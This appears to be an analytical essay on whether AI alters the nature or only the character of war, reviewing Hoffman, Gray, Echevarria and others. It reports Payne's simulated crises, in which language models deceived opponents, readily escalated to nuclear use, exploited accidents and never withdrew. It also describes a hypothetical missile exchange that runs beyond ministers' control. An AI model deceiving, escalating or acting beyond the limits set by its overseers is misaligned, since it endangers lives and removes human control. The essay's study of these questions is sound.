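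The Yom Kippur War of 1973 shows how much depends on orientation. Çalışkan and Liégeois report that Israeli intelligence relied so heavily on a secret means of listening in through phone and cable connections that it neglected other clear signs of an attack. Israel also assumed that Egypt would not start a war without sufficient power, so it dismissed the possibility of a limited operation along the Suez Canal, which is what Egypt launched. The case also gives some support to the side opposed to Johnson, because experienced people oriented themselves badly and a program that did not share their assumption might have raised the alarm.

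Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen make the most sweeping objection in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023). They argue that machine learning works by induction, or generalising from past cases, while command requires abduction, or reasoning from incomplete evidence to the best explanation. For example, a commander who learns that enemy trucks are driving away from the front has to guess whether the enemy is retreating, preparing a trick or fetching ammunition. They conclude that more data and computing power will not make AI fit for command, because the two kinds of logic are not interchangeable.

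This argument applies better to image-classification software than to the language models of 2026. When a computer program fails in an unfamiliar way, these models routinely generate several possible explanations, test them and discard the wrong ones. This does the job abduction is supposed to do, whatever one calls the underlying process. A more lasting difficulty is that testing a theory about a software fault carries almost no risk, whereas a commander may have to send soldiers forward to test a theory about the enemy.

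Another common objection does not address Hoffman's argument. *The Continuing Relevance of Clausewitz*, also in Military Strategy Magazine, argues that neither AI nor any other foreseeable technology will remove chance from war, and describes dealing with chance as essentially the commander's art. Hoffman agrees that chance will remain, but asks whether machines might learn that art.

### Forecasting contests and simulated crises

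Forecasting contests test one part of that art, the ability to judge what is likely from incomplete evidence. On the website Metaculus, people and AI systems assign probabilities to future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before.

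Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a separate comparison of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points.

Nobody knew the answers when the systems made their forecasts, so these results are evidence against the view that machines can handle only situations like those in their training data. The results are consistent with the argument of Goldfarb and Lindsay, who expected machines to become good at prediction and thought the difficulty lay elsewhere.

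The contests also leave out much of what a commander does. Someone else chooses the questions and words them so that the answers will be clear, but a general has to notice which question matters. Noticing what others would miss is the core of coup d'oeil. Unlike a general facing an enemy, forecasters seldom have to predict the actions of people who are trying to fool them. Handel points out that most of Clausewitz's complaints about unreliable intelligence concern the heat of battle, when there is less time to check reports than in strategic planning. Forecasting therefore resembles the work of a strategic intelligence staff more than that of a commander under fire.

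In Kenneth Payne's 21 simulated nuclear crises, language models faced an opponent. They reasoned about what the other side believed and tried to deceive it by signalling one intention and acting on another. A commander needs these skills, which go beyond predicting events from the outside. But the models also readily turned to nuclear weapons, and according to Payne none of them ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw. At most they reduced the level of violence. This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction well, because the models could work out what an opponent might do but showed poor judgment about what was worth doing.

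Even so, the games were very different from command in war. The models chose their moves from a ladder of options that Payne had written in advance, and they played only against each other. They did not have to deal with a late battalion, a broken radio or a frightened staff. No one died if they chose badly, and a model may behave differently when it treats a crisis as fiction. Neither a contest nor a game can show whether a machine has, or needs, anything equivalent to the courage that Clausewitz counted as part of genius.

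### Hoffman's timetable

Hoffman gave different dates for different developments. In the *Parameters* article he put deep-learning AI "at least a decade or more" away, which is odd because the Go program he admired already used deep learning. At West Point he said autonomy "beyond narrow task-specific applications" was at least a decade or two off, which meant 2028 at the earliest. He described only the new element as "decades" away.

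He was too cautious about the technology. Eight years after the West Point talk, the same general-purpose models could forecast world events, play the leader of a nuclear power and work on software for hours without supervision. Armies may take much longer to trust such systems with a battle, and building a weapon that can cope with whatever happens on a battlefield is harder than building a program that works on a screen.

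Hoffman's date for the new element cannot be checked, because he did not explain what would justify recognizing it. Rapid progress makes it more likely that machines will match good commanders at particular tasks well before the "decades" he predicted have passed. But a machine that planned for a government better than any general would still serve that government's policy, so better performance alone would not give war a fourth element.

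## Whether these changes alter war's nature or only its character

Suppose two neighbouring states quarrel over a strait. Months before any fighting, each cabinet approves rules that let its automated missile batteries shoot down incoming missiles and fire back at launchers, radars and airfields, but not at cities. When the northern government later orders a strike on a southern radar station, the southern batteries fire back within seconds and the northern batteries return fire. The exchange continues for ten minutes, without anyone on either side making a decision, until the launchers run out of missiles. Ministers then learn that several hundred people are dead, some of them in a hospital hit by falling debris.

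Autonomous weapons would change how wars are fought, and therefore war's character. They would also change its nature, at least in degree, if Hoffman is right. Other writers reject that conclusion, sometimes because they define "nature" differently and sometimes because they expect different things of machines and people.

### Change by degree

Hoffman takes this last step from the military historian Antulio Echevarria. Echevarria (2003), in *Globalization and the Nature of War*, explains that Clausewitz followed a German philosophical tradition in giving war two natures. Its objective nature is what all wars share, such as violence, friction and chance. Its subjective nature is what makes each war different, including the armies, their doctrines and their weapons, which is roughly what most officers now call character. The two constantly affect each other. A new weapon can make war more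 or less violent or uncertain, though it will probably never remove either. The tendencies in the trinity can therefore change in "intensity, proportion, and relative role".

Hoffman builds on this in the *Parameters* article, arguing that new machines change how people fight, which changes the strength of passion, chance and reason. Since these three make up war's nature, that nature changes too. He asks whether defenders of an unchanging nature have set the standard too high by requiring one of the three to disappear before they accept a change. In the missile exchange, none of them disappears, but for ten minutes policy guides the fighting only through rules written months earlier. Chance plays a larger part because nobody can see where the debris is falling and order a pause.

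The balance among the trinity's elements differs from war to war. Britain and Argentina fought over the Falklands in 1982 with far less hatred than the militias in Bosnia ten years later. If every such difference changes war's nature, then its nature changes all the time and AI is not a special case. If only large differences change it, Hoffman needs to say how large they must be, but he doesn't.

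Hoffman first equates war's nature with its essence, but later concludes that autonomy will change war's nature while its "essence as politically directed violence" will endure. Both statements can be true only if "nature" has two layers, a fixed core and a shifting balance around it. The abstract fits this reading, since Hoffman writes that the essential elements are always present but can be altered. If so, his position is much closer to his opponents' than his wording suggests.

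Echevarria started from the same premises as Hoffman but reached a different conclusion. He was writing about the war against al-Qaeda, and thought that globalisation was strengthening political control, spreading hostility faster and perhaps adding to uncertainty. He still concluded that war "remains essentially Clausewitzian in nature".

### The chameleon and the French Revolution

Hoffman also relies on one sentence in *On War*. In the standard English translation, Clausewitz calls war more than a chameleon that "slightly adapts its characteristics to the given case", which suggests a change on the surface. But the German word is *Natur*, as the historian Hew Strachan has pointed out. In Echevarria's translation war is a genuine chameleon "since it alters its nature somewhat in each particular case". (Hoffman credits this wording to Werner Hahlweg, but the edition he cites is Hahlweg's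 edition of the German text.)

Hoffman infers from this that war can escalate into "a substantially different form". Echevarria reads the image similarly, saying that a chameleon changes colour but keeps the same organs, whereas war's internal tendencies also change. The German is evidence against the claim that Clausewitz thought war's nature completely fixed. It gives less support to "substantially", because Clausewitz wrote that war's nature changes "somewhat" from case to case. He gave this as his reason for calling war a chameleon, then added that it is also a trinity. He did not say that war changes more deeply than a chameleon does.

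Clausewitz's other writings contain better evidence. *War's Changing Character and Varying Nature* (Echevarria, 2017) discusses two documents that Clausewitz drafted on behalf of a group of reforming officers. One, from the spring of 1812, explains why they were resigning instead of serving in the corps that Prussia had to provide for Napoleon's army. The other, from 1813, deals with organising a militia. In both, Clausewitz wrote that the French Revolution had changed the nature of war. Before the Revolution, governments fought cautiously, like duellists settling a point of honour, and ordinary people took part only when forced to. Afterwards whole nations fought, and Napoleon could aim to destroy armies and conquer states. In a chapter of *On War* that he revised between 1828 and 1830, Clausewitz still described war's nature as composite and variable. Echevarria concludes that usually only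 war's character varies, but occasionally its entire nature changes.

Clausewitz's history was shaky, as Echevarria acknowledges. The Seven Years' War of 1756–63 was hardly a cautious duel, since Frederick the Great's account puts the battle deaths at about 853,000. Clausewitz also thought eighteenth-century war had changed in a way *contrary* to its true nature. He apparently used "nature" in two senses, one for the form war takes in a given age and one for a standard that does not change.

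Even so, these documents would support Hoffman's argument better than the chameleon does. If war's nature changed when whole peoples entered it, it might change again when robots allow them to leave. The "cabinet wars" Hoffman predicts are the kind of war that Clausewitz believed the Revolution had ended, though Hoffman does not make this connection in the *Parameters* article. The missile exchange only partly fits this pattern. The citizens of both states do not fight, but they are in great danger, and Clausewitz thought that danger had largely faded from eighteenth-century wars.

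### The case for an unchanging nature

Hoffman set out to question a view held by the strategist Colin Gray, whom he quotes as writing that "nothing essential changes" in the nature and function of strategy and war, whereas their character does change. Gray would find violence, opposing wills and a political purpose in the missile exchange, and conclude that war's nature is the same as ever. This position is very hard to refute with evidence, because if nature means only what all wars have in common, anything that varies belongs to character by definition, however much it varies.

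Williamson Murray's version relies more on facts. He counted fog and friction as part of war's nature, so his case depends on computers being unable to foresee an enemy's adaptations. In the week before the exchange, for example, southern engineers might have built decoys that look like launchers to northern software. If a computer could reliably predict such tricks, Murray would be wrong. Hoffman also expects friction to last, so they mostly disagree about what to call a change in war's nature.

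Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises offer a little evidence that having machines on both sides does not remove uncertainty about what the other side means. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), his account of the games, 86% of the matches included at least one accident, meaning an escalation beyond what the player intended. That figure is no guide to real wars, because Payne built accidents into the game, but the models' reactions are more informative. The models had trouble distinguishing accidents from deliberate escalation, and they sometimes exploited accidents. In the missile exchange, the southern software could have the same trouble interpreting a missile that veers towards a city.

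Garard and Friedman (2019), in *Clausewitzian Alchemy and the Modern Character of War*, took up the trinity in *Orbis* a few months after Hoffman. They argue that war's nature is not changing, only "the dominant relationships between the components of its nature". Hoffman's abstract describes AI as altering "the existing relationship" within the trinity, so the two articles describe a similar change but label it in opposite ways. Hoffman focuses on the balance among passion, chance and reason, while Garard and Friedman also ask how these forces combine with the people, the state and the military. During the missile exchange, for instance, reason acts through software controlled by the army rather than through a government in session.

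Garard and Friedman write that the forces and the groups can be "alloyed" in countless ways. The metaphor is useful because bronze with a lot of tin is still bronze, but it is a brittle metal that is good for bells and bad for swords, so anyone who has to fight with it needs to know the proportions.

### A tool under human control

Alloui-Cros (2022), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, reaches Gray's conclusion for AI specifically. The paper argues that war is above all a human activity and that AI is a tool people use in it. Automation is not new, since landmines also kill without anyone deciding at that moment, and armies have always tried to strike faster and from further away. Alloui-Cros accepts that missile combat may become so fast that only pre-programmed systems can react, but sees this as a continuation of the same trend.

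However, Alloui-Cros writes that machines that advise commanders leave war's nature unchanged only "as long as humans remain in control" and can reject what the machines propose. Nobody can reject anything during the ten-minute missile exchange. The ministers approved the rules beforehand, but that approval means little if a situation arises that nobody discussed, such as a hospital ship anchored beside a launcher.

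Alloui-Cros describes a trade-off that makes this problem hard to avoid. A machine that follows rigid rules is predictable, so the enemy can learn the rules and exploit them. A more flexible machine copes better with surprises, but it makes more mistakes and gives people less control. The two cabinets therefore cannot solve the problem just by writing better rules, because the more they let the software handle the unexpected, the less they decide in advance. How much control they keep is an empirical question, and engineers could study part of it by testing the software in situations its designers had not imagined.

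### Exceptions for minds that are not human

Some writers who think today's AI leaves war's nature intact make an exception for future machines. In *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, Compagnoni (2023) responds to Alloui-Cros's conclusion that AI does not change war's nature, calling it "probably correct" for the systems of the time. The exception is an artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities as broad as a human's) that is also conscious and far more intelligent than people.

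Two superintelligent machines might calculate how a battle would end, agree on the answer and destroy their own forces accordingly, without fighting. Clausewitz considered this kind of "war by algebra" and ruled it out because human passion would prevent it. A machine that attacked without a freely chosen purpose would not be waging war, and Compagnoni calls the result "an unnatural disaster". War also requires some shared understanding between the sides. People do not wage war on apes or cats, and a superintelligent machine might not wage war on people for the same reason. If such machines formed a society and fought among themselves, their wars would have their own nature. Human wars would continue, but if these machines took part, chance or policy might no longer be part of them. Compagnoni thinks passion might be the only constant, perhaps because a machine that valued itself very highly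 would live in permanent fear.

Much of this is speculation, as Compagnoni acknowledges, and the part about chance is doubtful. Compagnoni concedes that perfect knowledge is impossible but expects a superintelligent machine to face no friction compared to humans. That might be true against a human enemy, but Murray's objection applies again if the enemy is an equally intelligent machine, because each side's intelligence would make it harder to predict.

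The missile exchange involves no such mind, so it falls outside the exception. But Compagnoni, like Hoffman, predicts that even unconscious systems kept within policy limits would reduce the role of policy once a conflict had started. Hoffman counts a weaker role for policy as a change in war's nature, while Compagnoni looks for cases in which an element becomes irrelevant.

Milevski makes a similar exception for an AI that could devise its own strategy, because its intelligence might be "inherently alien" to people. He does not explain which of the three forces such an AI would remove, or why. In the missile exchange, the software carries out a strategy that ministers wrote, so the trinity still applies.

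Milevski's main argument is more useful here. Any strategy is a theory of how to succeed, and a good one allows for the hostility it will provoke and for things going wrong. Russia's 2022 plan for invading Ukraine ignored how Ukrainians had felt about Russia since 2014, and it could work only if everything went right. The missile rules have similar gaps, because neither cabinet planned for debris falling on a hospital or for the fury that follows.

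Milevski holds that each force matters somewhere in a war's causes, conduct or consequences. During the missile exchange, people have no time to feel hatred and the software is incapable of it. But hatred may have shaped the rules beforehand, and the deaths at the hospital will produce more of it. A war can therefore be full of passion even if no people fight in one of its battles.

### De Roucy-Rochegonde and the altered human

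De Roucy-Rochegonde argues that AI is already changing war's nature and that this does not require a superhuman machine. Unlike Echevarria, she thinks Clausewitz believed this nature was immutable. She starts from his description of war as an act of human will. If AI changes how people think, act and relate to violence, it also changes war, an indirect effect she calls an anthropological ricochet.

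As evidence, she cites research showing that regular users of satellite navigation make less use of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in spatial memory. She fears that soldiers who leave analysis to software will lose judgment in a similar way, until their will amounts to approving what a system suggests. She adds the philosopher Robert Sparrow's idea of a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and no person can fully answer for it. In the missile exchange, nobody chose to hit the hospital, and the ministers, programmers and officers could each blame someone else.

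In the years before the ten minutes, ministers may have approved rules they did not understand, on the advice of officers who had stopped questioning the software. Alloui-Cros instead expects AI to take over practical details and leave people free to concentrate on politics, psychology and ethics. This disagreement is about facts, so researchers could test it by giving experienced officers a series of recommendations, some wrong, and checking whether those who had worked with such systems for years caught fewer errors.

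The navigation research is only suggestive, because finding one's way around a city is very different from commanding troops. Even if de Roucy-Rochegonde is right about soldiers, she needs a further argument to show that war's nature changes. Mass schooling and military drill also altered how soldiers thought and obeyed, and few theorists concluded that war's nature had changed. She can reply that those soldiers still made their own decisions, whereas AI affects the ability to decide. That reply is reasonable, but it shows only that the change is unusually deep. Someone using Gray's definition would still call it a change in war's character.

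### What evidence could settle

Hoffman and Gray could agree on every detail of the missile exchange, including every launch and every line of the rules, and still disagree about whether war's nature had changed. So could Garard and Friedman. Their dispute is about whether "nature" covers the balance among the elements or only their presence.

If a faulty radar reading had started the exchange instead of a northern order, neither government would have chosen to fight that morning. One could then reasonably call the ten minutes a terrible accident that became a war only if ministers decided to continue. If the southern software had added power stations to its target list by itself, Alloui-Cros's condition would plainly fail, and Hoffman's claim that political direction had weakened would be much stronger. That claim would be weaker if the ministers had held a working off switch throughout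 and chosen not to use it.

The choice of word can still have practical effects. According to Echevarria, Prussia's leaders went to war in 1806 without grasping that the French Revolution had produced a different kind of war, and Napoleon crushed them. By 1813 Prussia had reformed and could field more than 260,000 troops, many of them drawn from the wider population. Today, a government that believes political control is part of war's unchanging nature may assume it will keep that control without working to secure it, while one that believes AI has changed war's nature may wrongly expect friction to disappear.

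### Who has answered Hoffman

Few writers engage directly with the *Orbis* article. Gray and Murray wrote the passages quoted here before it appeared. Garard and Friedman published in the same journal in the same year, but they do not mention Hoffman or AI in their abstract. Alloui-Cros and Compagnoni both ask almost exactly Hoffman's question but do not list him in their references, and de Roucy-Rochegonde does not cite him either.

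Two works cite other texts by Hoffman. Hunter and Bowen's 2023 article on AI and command cites the *Parameters* version in four notes. Milevski names him among the experts whose interpretations the article draws on, but cites a 2020 piece in *Joint Force Quarterly* about strategies as theories of success. The arguments against a change in war's nature therefore apply to Hoffman's position but were not written as replies to it, and none of Alloui-Cros, Compagnoni, Milevski and de Roucy-Rochegonde discusses his suggestion that machine reasoning might become a new element of war.
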